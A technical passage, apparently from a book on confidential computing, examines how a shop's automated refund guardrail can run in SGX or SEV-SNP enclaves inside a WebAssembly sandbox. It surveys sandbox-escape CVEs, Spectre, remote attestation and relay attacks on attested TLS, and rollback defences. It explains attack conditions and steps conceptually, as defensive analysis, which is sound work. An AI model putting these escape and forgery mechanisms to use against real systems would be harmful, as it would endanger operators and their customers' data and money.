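On a rented server, the shop can run the guardrail process in an enclave, with the Wasm runtime and the module inside it. This is the two-way sandbox again, with the enclave keeping administrators out of the guardrail and the Wasm runtime keeping the module away from the credential.

In *AccTEE*, Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues (2019) describe what they believe was the first system to combine SGX and Wasm in this way. They wanted cloud customers and providers to be able to trust the same bill. A customer can't tell whether a provider overstates the computing time used, and the provider can't see into the customer's enclave to measure it. AccTEE adds instructions to the customer's module that count the work it does. The Wasm sandbox prevents the customer's code from changing the counter, and the enclave prevents the provider from doing so. In their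 tests, the accounting added at most 10% overhead, which doesn't include the overhead of running Wasm in an enclave.

Twine extended the approach to general programs. *A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX* reports its use at Credora, which scores cryptocurrency borrowers' credit from their private trading positions. Credora keeps its scoring code secret, but Twine is open source, so borrowers can inspect the sandbox and check by attestation that the enclave runs it. A fraud-prevention company could supply secret refund rules to the shop in the same way, because Twine can fetch a module over an encrypted connection after attestation. The shop would know that the rules couldn't send its customers' data anywhere, but it would still have to trust that the rules were good.

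Twine doesn't solve the problem of the hourly limit. SGX has no clock of its own, so Twine gets the time from the operating system and makes sure it never goes backwards. A hostile host can still move the clock forward. Twine also encrypts the files a module writes, but it can't detect when someone replaces a file with an older copy.

Later projects brought Wasm to other enclaves, including WaTZ for Arm TrustZone in 2022 and Enarx for both Intel and AMD processors. The company behind Enarx closed in 2023, and Thijsman and colleagues now consider it impractical to deploy. Their own system, 2cVM, runs on AMD SEV-SNP but is a prototype that has had no formal audit. They also describe a related commercial product, Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, which applies OPA rules to HTTP messages. It separates programs with containers, which they consider a weaker boundary. There is little security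 research on these combinations. *Research on WebAssembly Runtimes* (2024) found eight articles on Wasm runtimes in enclaves, of which seven presented new runtimes and only one analysed security.

Speed measurements are easier to find. The table gives running times relative to the same program compiled to native code and run outside any enclave, so 2× means twice as long.

| Workload | Enclave | Wasm alone | Wasm in the enclave |
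|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix–vector multiplication (Thijsman and colleagues) | SEV-SNP | 1.05× | 1.06× |
| Database in memory, inserts and single-record reads (Thijsman and colleagues) | SEV-SNP | about 2× | about 2× |
| Database in memory, full scans (Thijsman and colleagues) | SEV-SNP | about 1.5× | about 1.5× |
| 5,000 image classifications (Thijsman and colleagues) | SEV-SNP | 1.12× | 1.14× |
| Database in memory, mixed benchmark (Twine, 2023) | SGX | 1.7× | about 3.6× |
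| Symmetric encryption (Twine, 2023) | SGX | 1.2× | 1.3× |
| Public-key cryptography (Twine, 2023) | SGX | 3.3× | 5.1× |
| Encrypted network connections (Twine, 2023) | SGX | 2.4× | 3.6× |

The 3.6× slowdown for Twine's database is the product of two averages in the paper, 1.7× for Wasm and a further 2.1× for SGX. The cryptography results somewhat understate Wasm's slowdown, because the researchers ran the native version without the processor's encryption instructions, which Wasm code can't use. The enclave slows programs more on SGX than on AMD's hardware. On SGX it can add as much time as Wasm does, and more when a program outgrows the protected memory. On an older chip with 93 megabytes available, Twine's random reads from an in-memory database went from 2.9 times the native running time to 17.6 times once the database no longer fitted. In production, Credora's software did much better,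 running at 0.7 to 1.17 times its original native speed.

None of these benchmarks measures a policy decision. For a rule with four comparisons, entering and leaving an SGX enclave may well take longer than evaluating the rule. The 2023 Twine paper cites a median of 14,170 processor cycles for such a switch, or about 4 microseconds on its 3.8-gigahertz test machine. At ten refunds an hour, that delay would be negligible for the shop.

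The fraud classifier is a poor fit for Wasm, however. A 32-bit module can address at most 4 gigabytes, and the classifier's weights take up 16. Speed is also a problem, because Wasm's strict floating-point rules forbid some optimizations that native compilers can make. A native build of Thijsman and colleagues' small image classifier that used those optimizations ran in less than half the time of the Wasm version. The shop would do better to run the classifier as native code in the same enclave and pass its score to the rule module as part of `input`.

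## How WebAssembly sandboxes fail

The sandbox confines the refund module only if the compiler, the processor and the host functions all work as intended. Even then, a request can corrupt the module's memory and cause a wrong verdict.

| Where the failure arises | What an attacker may gain | How it shows | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or runtime | The host application's memory, including the credential | Sometimes a crash, often nothing | Prompt updates; a separate process for the runtime |
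| The module's own code | A false verdict | An approval that looks normal | Memory-safe languages; a second check outside the module |
| Speculative execution in the processor | Secrets, but no power to change anything | Nothing in any log | Compiler defences; keeping secrets in another process |
| Host functions | Whatever those functions can reach | File or network activity that looks normal | Few functions, each with a narrow purpose |

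### Bugs in the compiler and runtime

On 9 April 2026, the Wasmtime project published fixes for 12 security flaws, three times as many as in all of 2025, and rated two of them critical. According to the Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the developers found 11 of the 12 during a three-week search with language-model tools. They built a system of AI agents that analysed the code and tried to confirm each suspected bug with a working demonstration. The system found nothing new after the second week.

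Six of the 11 flaws were in Wasmtime's two compilers, which turn a module into machine code. Cranelift is the default, and Winch is a newer alternative. A compiler bug is especially dangerous because the compiler also generates the bounds checks.

The critical flaw in Cranelift, CVE-2026-34971, meant that a malicious module could read and write the host application's memory even though its accesses passed the bounds check. To read an item from an array, a program shifts the item's index left, which multiplies it by the item's size, and adds the result to the array's starting address. 64-bit Arm (aarch64) processors can shift, add and load in one instruction, but only for certain shift amounts. Cranelift tested for those amounts incorrectly, so it sometimes used the combined instruction with a shift amount the instruction didn't support. The bounds check was then done on the correct address,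 which was inside the module's memory, but the load used a different address, possibly far outside it.

The project's advisory, which Julia's *Wasmtime* reproduces in the Julia programming language's security database, lists the conditions for an escape:

- The machine has an aarch64 processor, and Wasmtime compiles with Cranelift.
- The module uses a 64-bit linear memory. Wasmtime accepts such modules by default.
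- The operator has turned off Wasmtime's defences against Spectre, a processor flaw explained below. They are on by default, but they also go off if the operator disables the page-fault method of catching bad accesses.

The default settings therefore prevented the escape, but only by luck, because the Spectre defences serve a different purpose and Cranelift happens never to produce the faulty kind of load when they are on. The refund module has a 32-bit memory and could not have triggered the bug, but a hostile supplier could have sent one with a 64-bit memory instead. The shop's rules don't need 64-bit memories, so it can switch off support for them.

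Severity scores are only a rough guide to such a flaw. The Bytecode Alliance gave this one 9.0 out of 10, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) gives it 7.8. GitLab's score uses an older version of the scale and assumes that the attacker needs local access.

The other critical flaw affected only users who chose Winch. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34987* reports a working demonstration on aarch64 and a theoretical risk on x86-64 (Intel and AMD). The empty addresses that Wasmtime reserves around a module's memory did not reliably stop the attack.

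In October, the project fixed two more escapes through Cranelift that the April search had missed, and rated each 9.9. According to OffSeq's database entry *CVE-2026-115889* (2026), compiling a very large or specially crafted function could overflow a number that Cranelift uses to refer to intermediate results, so the machine code used the wrong result. Version 43.0.0, already out in April, didn't have this bug, but the long-term version 36 kept it until October. The second flaw affected only aarch64, where a jump table with more than about 256,000 destinations could send the program to the wrong place, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026). A refund policy doesn't need functions or jump tables that large, so limiting their size in purchased modules would probably have blocked both attacks.

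The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) notes that aarch64 users who had installed April's fixes were still exposed to the second flaw. It adds that an attacker must get a vulnerable version of Wasmtime to compile a module they control, and that the maintainers had reported no attacks. In December, OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026) listed another flaw, scored 9.8, in which jump distances could overflow, bringing the number of flaws with critical scores to at least five in eight months.

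Cranelift has had a sandbox bug on x86-64 too. Fastly, a company that runs customers' Wasm modules on its servers, found it in 2021. When the compiler widened a 32-bit offset to 64 bits, it sometimes filled the new half with ones instead of zeros, which turned a large offset into a negative number. Fastly's *Memory access due to code generation flaw in Cranelift module* explains that a module could then reach up to 2 gigabytes before the start of its memory. Wasmtime now leaves those 2 gigabytes of addresses empty, which would block these accesses.

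Fastly's engineers were monitoring modules for unusual behaviour and noticed the bug when one uploaded by a university researcher behaved oddly. They found no module that exploited it. They recompiled every customer's module, because fixing a compiler does not repair the machine code it has already produced. The shop would have to do the same with any compiled copy of its rules.

Operators will probably have less time to install such fixes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to a project, down from 90. The company expects that if one model can find a bug, another soon will. Old versions may get no fix, since Wasmtime supports most releases for two months and every twelfth one for two years.

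The danger to the shop depends on who supplies the WebAssembly module that contains its rules. A dishonest fraud-prevention company that supplies the module can choose its memory type and put a giant function in it, while a customer who can only send refund requests can do neither.

### Corruption inside the module

A customer can still send a request that exploits a bug inside the module. *Everything Old Is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) shows that a memory bug in a C program can be easier to exploit after compilation to Wasm than in a native program. An operating system can make a native program's constants read-only, place its data at unpredictable addresses and leave unmapped gaps between regions. Wasm's linear memory holds constants, ordinary variables and much of the stack in one writable array, so an overflow in one can overwrite the next without causing a fault.

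Researchers have demonstrated complete attacks in a browser, in the Node.js server environment and in a standalone runtime. In each case, the attacker corrupted the module's data so that the module misused a function its host had legitimately provided, which didn't require breaking the sandbox.

The refund module has no function that makes payments, so an attacker would probably target its verdict. An overflow can change the 20,000-cent limit only if the compiler has stored the limit in the module's data rather than in an instruction. An attacker might also change the amount in the parsed request from 2,000 dollars to 150 after the module has read it. The host application would then receive a well-formed approval, with no trap and no error in the log.

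Writing the rules in Rego, which has no pointers, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. OPA combines each compiled policy with a support library written largely in C, and that library parses the request's JSON. A bug in the parser could corrupt a correctly written policy.

Changes to WebAssembly since 2020 have mostly helped languages other than C. Version 3.0 of the standard, completed in 2025, lets a module store typed objects that the runtime manages outside linear memory. Compilers for languages such as Kotlin and Dart can use these objects, which a stray pointer cannot overwrite. Version 3.0 also lets a module have several separate memories, so a developer could put the limits in one and the incoming request in another. But C compilers still normally put everything in a single memory, and the standard has no way to make part of it read-only.

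Two precautions add little overhead. The host application can start a fresh instance for every request, so that corruption from one customer's request doesn't affect the next decision. *Prevent Wasm Compiler Bugs Early* reports that Fastly does this. Data must then be parsed again for each request, but the extra time hardly matters for a refund. The guardrail process can also check the amount against a fixed ceiling before paying it. Setting the ceiling well above the normal limit, perhaps at 500 dollars, lets the shop adjust its rules without changing this code.

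### Speculative execution

A processor often reaches a branch before it has computed which path the program will take. It predicts the path and continues, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. But the discarded work may have loaded data into the processor's cache, which makes later accesses to that data faster. Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, use these timing differences to reveal what the processor read during the discarded work.

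A bounds check is a branch whose outcome the processor may predict. After many valid offsets, it may predict that the next one is valid too and load a value from outside the module's memory before the check finishes. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, so the module never receives the value directly. But if the next instructions used that value to choose another address to load, the cache holds a trace of it. A module that can time memory accesses precisely may be able to recover the value.

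The usual defence adds a step that depends on the result of the comparison, not on the processor's guess. If the offset is too large, this step replaces it with a harmless address before the load can use it. Wasmtime's *Security* page describes this kind of protection for linear-memory accesses with explicit checks. By default, 32-bit memories rely on reserved addresses instead, so they have no check to mispredict. Function-table and jump-table lookups still need checks, and Wasmtime protects those too.

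Those defences cover only some forms of the attack. A malicious module can also train the processor's predictor so that other code, such as the host application or another customer's module, leaks its own secrets. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2021) addressed both problems in *Swivel*, a modified Wasm compiler. It divides a program into straight-line blocks, each of which makes its own memory accesses safe without relying on a check in an earlier block. A wrong prediction can then lead only to the start of another safe block.

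They built one version for existing processors and another that uses newer Intel security features, and tested each in two forms. The forms that randomize addresses to make attacks harder slowed a set of standard programs by up to 10.3%. The forms meant to eliminate the attacks slowed the programs by 3.3% to 240.2%. This wide range may help explain why Wasmtime ships narrower defences.

The refund module's limited imports also help here. It has no clock, so it would struggle to measure the cache, although an accomplice might learn something from how long the guardrail takes to answer. A successful attack causes no crash and alters no data, so the shop could not rely on its logs to find one. It is safer to keep the credential out of the process that runs the module.

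### Host functions that allow too much

An attacker needs no bug if the host application gives the module too much access. Suppose the refund module has to read a list of customers who have abused refunds, and a developer lets it read and write the guardrail's whole working directory. That directory also contains the payment credential, the classifier's threshold, the refund log and the stored machine code of the rule module. A malicious module could raise the threshold or delete log entries. It could also escape the sandbox by replacing the stored machine code.

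Read-only access would prevent the changes but still reveal the credential. If the module could also call a general function for making web requests, it could send the credential to its author, who could then issue refunds without going through the guardrail. The module might also use that function to reach other services in the shop that accept any request from the guardrail's machine.

The guardrail could avoid these risks by passing the relevant part of the list to the module as data, as it does with the refund count. If the list is too long for that, the guardrail could offer a function that takes a customer number and returns yes or no. Even a narrow function must check its arguments. A module passes text by giving an offset and a length, and the host function must check that the range they describe lies within the module's memory before copying. Three of the April flaws came from code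 that copies strings between components, and two of those could cause out-of-bounds reads or writes.

Wasmtime's own file functions have also failed to enforce the host application's restrictions. In May 2026, the project fixed a flaw that it rated high severity (Crichton, 2026, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*). A module with permission only to read a file could empty it, because the code did not treat truncating a file as writing to it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026), the flaw affects only host applications that let a module change a directory but not write to the files in it. If the shop kept its list of abusive customers in such a directory, a module could have erased the list.

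Similar flaws followed. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-58494* describes how a module could overwrite read-only files by renaming them or creating hard links (additional names for the same file). RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* gives another flaw in the file restrictions a score of 8.8. An older Windows bug, recorded in Ecosyste.ms' *Wasmtime doesn't fully sandbox all the Windows device filenames*, let a module with access to any directory reach attached devices. Wasmtime blocked device names such as "COM1" but not the same names with a superscript digit. All these attacks require some file access, so a refund module without file functions could not have used them.

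### How well the defences work

Memory-safe languages help most in the module itself, where they prevent much of the corruption that Lehmann and colleagues studied. They help less in the compiler. Wasmtime is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors in its own code, but it can still produce wrong machine code.

Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, can find such mistakes, but Wasmtime's developers have not used it everywhere. They fuzz the compilers continuously on x86-64 but not on aarch64, because the Google service they use has no aarch64 machines. They do not know whether fuzzing on aarch64 would have found the April bugs. They are more confident that fuzzing would have found the string flaws. They had written individual tests for both valid and invalid strings, but their fuzzing checked only that valid strings passed correctly between components.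 They now plan to explore fuzzing with invalid input and to require language-model searches for bugs in new features at their highest level of support.

Formal verification aims to prove that the compiler handles every input correctly. Cranelift uses rules to replace patterns of intermediate operations with machine instructions, and researchers had proved many of these rules correct against a mathematical model. The bug behind CVE-2026-34971 was in one of the rules, but it first appeared in version 32.0.0, and nobody had updated the model to match. Once the developers updated it, the verification tool flagged the bug. They now want to run the proofs on every change to the rules.

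Such proofs cover only part of the compiler. Fastly's bug arose when Cranelift reloaded a value it had temporarily moved out of a register, so a proof of the translation rules alone might well have missed it. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) goes further with two compilers. One has a machine-checked proof that its output stays inside the sandbox, and the other translates modules into safe Rust and relies on Rust's checks. Neither can protect a credential that the host application gives the module through a carelessly written function.

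A process or virtual machine around the runtime limits the damage from undiscovered bugs. For this reason, Fastly uses operating-system protections in addition to Wasm. The shop's current design lacks this layer, because one process contains both the runtime and the credential. The shop could split that process in two. The first would run the rule module, with no network access and no secrets except the current request. The second would hold the credential, check the fixed ceiling and make the payment.

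A module that escaped would then control only the first process. It could approve bad refunds, which a malicious module can do without escaping, but it would need another flaw, in the operating system or the processor, to get the credential. The extra message between processes would take far less time than the payment. On a rented server, both processes can run in the same confidential VM, whose guest operating system keeps them apart.

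## Checking an enclave by remote attestation

If the shop moves its guardrail to a rented confidential VM, it can't put the payment credential in the VM's boot image, because the provider can read that image. It has to start the VM without the credential, check what software is running, and send the credential only if the check passes. A small program on a computer in the shop's office can do this.

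### The check, step by step

On AMD SEV-SNP, the exchange goes like this:

1. The office program sends the guardrail a random number, the challenge.
2. The guardrail generates a key pair, hashes the challenge together with the public key, and gives the hash to the security processor.
3. The security processor puts the hash into a report of about one kilobyte, adds the measurement, the firmware versions and the machine's settings, and signs it all.
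4. The office program checks the report.

Asad and colleagues list the checks, and each one blocks a different trick.

| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| AMD's certificates lead from its root key to the key of this chip | Anyone could sign a report with a home-made key |
| AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate | A key that AMD has withdrawn would still pass |
| The signature matches the report | The host could edit the report |
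| The firmware is recent enough | The host could run old firmware with known flaws |
| Debug mode is off | The host could have the machine's memory decrypted |
| The measurement is the expected one | A modified guardrail would pass |
| The report contains the right challenge and public key | The host could present an old report, or one made for a different connection |

The office program needs its own copy of AMD's root certificate. If it downloaded the root each time, an attacker on the network could substitute a false one.

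Even large companies have got these checks wrong. WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI features such as message summaries in SEV-SNP machines so that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, can't read the messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit that found 28 problems, eight of them serious. One problem was that the reports contained no challenge, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its report and keys and used them to impersonate it indefinitely.

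WhatsApp also read the firmware version from the report, where compromised firmware could falsify it. AMD derives each chip's signing key partly from the firmware version, so the version in the chip's certificate is reliable. Meta now checks the certificate and has added fresh random data to each report.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, names the parties to such a check in its RATS architecture, RFC 9334. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, summarises their roles. The attester (here, the guardrail's virtual machine) produces evidence (the signed report). The verifier compares the evidence with endorsements, such as AMD's certificates, and with reference values, such as the expected measurement, then issues an attestation result. The relying party decides how to act on that result. The shop's office program is both verifier and relying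 party.

RATS defines two ways to route the messages. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to the verifier. In the passport model, the attester takes its evidence to the verifier and then shows the result to relying parties. The passport model would suit the payment company if it wanted its own assurance about the guardrail. The company wouldn't have to understand AMD's reports, but it would have to trust the verifier and decide how old a result it would accept.

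### Where the expected measurement comes from

The security processor builds the measurement page by page. At each step, it hashes the previous result together with the page's address, its type and a hash of its contents. Changing one byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, gives a different measurement.

The shop can calculate the right value in advance with a tool such as sev-snp-measure. The shop gives the tool the start-up firmware, the Linux kernel, the kernel's command line, the number of virtual processors and the initial ramdisk, a small set of files that the kernel loads into memory at start-up. If the shop built the firmware, kernel and ramdisk itself, it knows what software the value represents.

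If a fraud-prevention company built the program, the shop can't learn what the code does from the measurement alone. The company can publish its source code, but the shop still needs to know that this source produced this program. A reproducible build lets the shop check, because anyone who compiles the source gets the same bytes and so the same measurement. Reproducible builds are hard to achieve, since a timestamp in one file or an unpinned library version can change the result. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress toward them but that full reproducibility remained difficult.

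A dishonest supplier could still publish one program for everybody and run another for a single target. Public release logs make this harder. The best-known example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices on Apple's servers. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build to a log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose attested measurements match an entry. Devices therefore wouldn't connect to a server running a build made for one target unless Apple had published that build in the log, where researchers could find it. Apple has also released a virtual research environment in which outsiders can test its claims.

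Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* notes that the messaging service Signal already had clients check an SGX enclave's measurement against open-source code in 2017.

A log can't make a bad build safe, and it's a deterrent only if someone examines the entries. Its operator might also show researchers one version and a victim another, so outside parties need to compare copies.

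### What the measurement leaves out

In a typical SEV-SNP launch, the measurement covers the firmware, kernel, command line, initial ramdisk and starting state of the processor. It doesn't cover files the machine reads from disk later, programs it downloads, or changes made while it runs. If the shop keeps its rule module on an ordinary virtual disk, the provider can replace the 200-dollar limit with 2,000 and the report will look the same.

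Configuration can be as dangerous as code. WhatsApp's machines loaded environment variables, which are named settings for programs, after the measurement. Trail of Bits showed that an insider at Meta could have used the variable `LD_PRELOAD` to make a program load and run malicious code when it started. The machine would still have passed attestation. Meta now restricts the characters these settings may contain and rejects dangerous variables.

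The auditors found a similar gap in the ACPI tables, the hardware descriptions that a host gives to a virtual machine (VM). False tables could describe devices with access to memory that should be private. Contrast, Edgeless Systems' software for running containers in confidential VMs, had a related flaw. GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) explains that ACPI tables can contain small programs, which the Linux kernel runs with extensive access to the machine. A host could put its own program in the tables.

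The shop's rule module is small enough to go in the initial ramdisk, which the security processor measures directly. The classifier's 16 gigabytes of weights are too large for that, so they go on a read-only disk that Linux checks with a feature called dm-verity. It hashes each block of the disk and combines the hashes in a tree with a single root hash. The shop puts the root hash on the kernel's command line, which the measurement covers, and the kernel checks each block against the tree when reading it.

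Frequently changing prompts and rules need a more flexible method. After loading them, the guardrail lists their hashes, hashes the list and includes the result in the data that the security processor signs. The office program also receives the list, so it can see which rules are in force. It can rely on the list because the measurement covers the guardrail program that made it. But the guardrail must hash the same copy that it loads into memory, because the host could change the file between two reads. Meta publishes comparable records for WhatsApp, and NCC Group (2025) reviewed the transparency proofs for WhatsApp's enclave images and language-model prompts.

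### Tying the evidence to the connection

A correct, recent report can still come from the wrong machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026) separates two requirements. Evidence must be produced for the current request, which rules out replay, and it must come from the intended machine and application, which rules out relay. If the report contained only the challenge, a malicious host could respond to the office program in the guardrail's place, forward the challenge to the real guardrail and pass back the genuine report. The office program would then send the credential to the host.

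To prevent this, designers tie the report to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. In a TLS handshake, each side sends a temporary public value and keeps a matching secret. Each then combines its secret with the other's public value to compute the same shared secret, and both derive the session's encryption keys from it. The server also signs the handshake with a private key that matches the public key in its certificate.

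If the signed report contains a hash of the certificate's public key, a host that copies the report can't complete the TLS handshake without the private key. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) used this approach and warned of relay attacks when the report isn't tied to the key.

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet showed that the approach is weaker than it looks. Their paper, *Intra-handshake.fail*, which the ESORICS security conference accepted for 2026, examines systems that send the evidence during the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, summarise the results. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of linking evidence to a connection:

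- the random number that every TLS client sends;
- a separate challenge for attestation;
- the early exporter, a value that TLS can derive near the start of a handshake;
- the server's public key;
- the challenge with the early exporter;
- the challenge with the public key;
- all three of the challenge, the early exporter and the public key.

ProVerif found relay attacks against all seven. To attack the common combination of challenge and public key, the attacker needs the certificate's private key. The attacker forwards the challenge to the genuine guardrail and receives a genuine report. It then substitutes its own temporary value in the handshake, signs with the stolen key and presents the report. All the office program's checks pass, and the credential goes to the attacker.

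Any such link is limited because the evidence is produced too early to contain a value derived from the keys for application data. Formulas in slides by Sardar (2026) show that those keys depend on a record of the handshake up to the server's final message. The evidence is itself part of that record.

How much the attack matters depends on how the private key leaks. An attacker who can read all the guardrail's memory could instead wait for the credential to arrive there. But a key can also leak without the rest of memory being exposed. Sardar (2026) mentions bugs in code and keys that someone outside the enclave supplies while it is running. Sardar and colleagues also list poor random numbers as a cause, citing a flaw that could make some AMD processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success.

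#### The suppliers' replies

The official vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, concerns only Cocos AI, an open-source platform for confidential computing. CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, which relays an article in The Register, also names Contrast and WhatsApp's Private Processing.

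Cocos AI's developers accepted the finding. Miladinovic and colleagues wrote that their protocol was secure as long as the key stayed in the enclave, but that a careful design shouldn't depend on one assumption. In version 0.9.0, the developers moved attestation to after the handshake, a change Oina and Miladinovic describe in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*. Each side derives a value from the session's secrets and a new challenge, and the attestation report contains a hash of that value and the public key. An attacker in the middle has separate sessions with the client and the enclave, each with different secrets, so the forwarded report doesn't match.

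The only burden this order puts on the shop is that its office program must send nothing sensitive until it has checked the report. Even in this order, the check can fail if its details are wrong. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two more advisories, each with a score of 9.1. According to one, Cocos AI's SEV-SNP check could accept evidence in which the field for the challenge and key was empty or missing.

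The dispute over WhatsApp is partly about what counts as a fix. Trail of Bits wrote that Meta's use of the TLS client's random number tied each report to one connection. This stops replay, but the client sends the number unencrypted, so an attacker can copy it into a second connection to the real enclave. Sardar and colleagues therefore appear to be right that it doesn't stop relay. Trail of Bits itself recommends a value derived from the whole handshake. Meta's updated specification combines a challenge with the public key, but Sardar and colleagues still consider it vulnerable in their September draft, along with Contrast. The IETF has not endorsed the draft.

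Edgeless Systems acknowledged that Contrast was open to relay attacks, but its advisory stresses a different weakness. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks. (CVE-2026-100835)* (2026) says that Contrast accepted a valid report from any machine with the right software and firmware. An attacker could compromise a single machine in private and use it to impersonate one in a guarded data centre. Linking evidence to the session doesn't prevent this, because the compromised machine can produce correctly linked evidence, so the verifier also needs a list of trusted machines.

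AMD's reports can identify the chip, but some cloud providers use an alternative signing key that hides the chip's identity. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proof that a machine belongs to a particular organization. This would also address diversion, in which an attacker redirects a client to a different genuine enclave. The measurement doesn't include the server's name, so attestation alone can't distinguish two copies of the same program, according to slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM (2026). *TEE Anchor* treats diversion as a threat only if the other machine is open to physical attack. That seems too narrow for the shop, because a second genuine guardrail with its own refund count would double the hourly limit.

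Another supplier, Privasys, switched in September 2026 to attesting after the handshake, and the engineers behind one proposed IETF standard withdrew it. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the fault is in the protocol, not the hardware. His company, Anjuna, sells an alternative that attests each enclave first, gives it a secret, and uses the secret to set up later connections. The link then matters less often, but it still matters when the secret is first delivered, because the secret has to reach the right enclave.

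*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead links the report to the temporary public value that the server sends in the handshake. A stolen certificate key is then useless without the matching temporary secret, and anyone with that secret can read the connection under any of these designs. The method works without changes to the application if the system can show that the value came from inside the enclave.

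### Approving updates and withdrawing old versions

Every change to the measured software produces a new measurement. If the shop fixes a bug in its guardrail, it adds the new measurement to the office program's list, starts the new version, sends it the credential and removes the old measurement.

Removing the old value stops the office program from trusting the old version again, but a copy already running still has the credential. The shop should ask the payment company for a new credential at each update and cancel the previous one. Doing this at every launch also prevents the host from running two working copies at once.

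Maintaining a list of measurements is tedious if updates are frequent. AMD lets the shop sign a launch approval that contains the expected measurement and a version number. The security processor compares the approval with what the host loaded and refuses to start the machine if they differ. The report identifies the key that signed the approval, so the office program can check for the shop's key without knowing every measurement. But last year's guardrail also has a valid approval, so the program must require a minimum version number as well.

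The shop could instead leave the guardrail unchanged and let it load signed rules from disk. The report would need to include a hash of the rules, as described above, because a valid signature doesn't prove they are current.

AMD's firmware also needs updates. When AMD fixes a serious flaw, the office program should raise the minimum firmware version it accepts, but doing so immediately may lock out machines that have already installed the fix. Asad and colleagues explain that certificates for the new firmware can take time to appear, and a machine may keep signing with the key for the old version until they do.

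Sardar and colleagues say that most systems need repeated attestation, not just one check at the start. A daily check would show the shop whether the firmware is still acceptable. It would not reveal that an intruder had taken over the guardrail since launch, because every later report repeats the measurement taken at launch.

### Stopping the host from restoring an old refund count

Attestation can't detect a restored disk either. If the host restarts the guardrail from a disk image saved ten refunds ago, the code hasn't changed, so the report is valid and the office program sends the credential.

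A monotonic counter lets the guardrail detect the old file. For example, the guardrail might label the file with the counter value 40 when saving it, and ten refunds might then raise the counter to 50. After the restart, the guardrail stops because the file's label doesn't match the counter.

The order of operations is important. For each refund, the guardrail should:

1. save the new count with the next label;
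2. raise the counter and check that it now matches the label;
3. send the payment.

If the guardrail paid first, the host could cut the power before the counter rose, restore the previous file and repeat this until no orders were left to refund. When the guardrail pays last, a crash can leave a customer without a refund that has already been counted, or leave the file one step ahead of the counter. Staff can fix either problem. The check in the second step detects another copy of the guardrail using the same counter, because the counter will have risen further than expected.

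The host must not be able to reset or imitate the counter, so a counter that the provider's software simulates won't work. A hardware counter is also tied to one machine, so if that machine fails, the guardrail can't simply continue on another.

An external ledger, kept on a computer that the cloud provider doesn't control, such as the one in the shop's office, avoids this problem. Before each payment, the guardrail sends the ledger a hash of its new count and the next version number. The ledger accepts each version number only once, so two copies of the guardrail can't both record refund 41. After a restart, the guardrail requests the latest hash and compares it with the hash of the file on disk. The request includes a new random number, which the ledger signs along with its reply, so the host can't replay an old reply. If the host blocks the connection, the guardrail makes no payments.

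The guardrail also has to verify that it is connected to the right ledger, so the ledger's public key belongs in the measured software, not in a setting that the host can change. Contrast once had a comparable flaw involving data it needed after a restart. Its central component, the Coordinator, didn't verify the secret seed that someone supplied to restore it, according to OSV's *Contrast's unauthenticated recovery allows Coordinator impersonation* (2025). An attacker could set up a Coordinator that passed the other checks but used a seed the attacker had chosen.

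The shop could instead rely on the payment company's records, which would also solve the clock problem. But if the guardrail only reads those records, two copies of it could each count nine refunds and issue a tenth. To prevent this, the shop would still need to replace the credential at every launch or have the payment company enforce the limit.

### What a valid attestation establishes

If every check passes, the shop knows that a genuine AMD processor with acceptable firmware started the approved software, and that this software answered the current challenge. If the attestation is also soundly linked to the connection, the shop knows that the credential will reach that software.

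The attestation report still doesn't show that the software is sound. If the program's source isn't published, the report confirms only that a particular file is running, and the supplier's description of that file may be false. The report also doesn't rule out side channels or show that the guardrail examined a particular refund. Checking a particular refund requires evidence about individual responses.

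All of this assumes that attackers can't forge reports, but researchers have forged them on both major platforms. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a forgery by host software on AMD processors. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, forged Intel TDX reports with a small device on the memory bus. The shop could limit its losses by asking the payment company to cap the credential's total daily refunds. That cap would hold even if the office program had accepted a forged report.

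## Proving to a user that a guardrail ran

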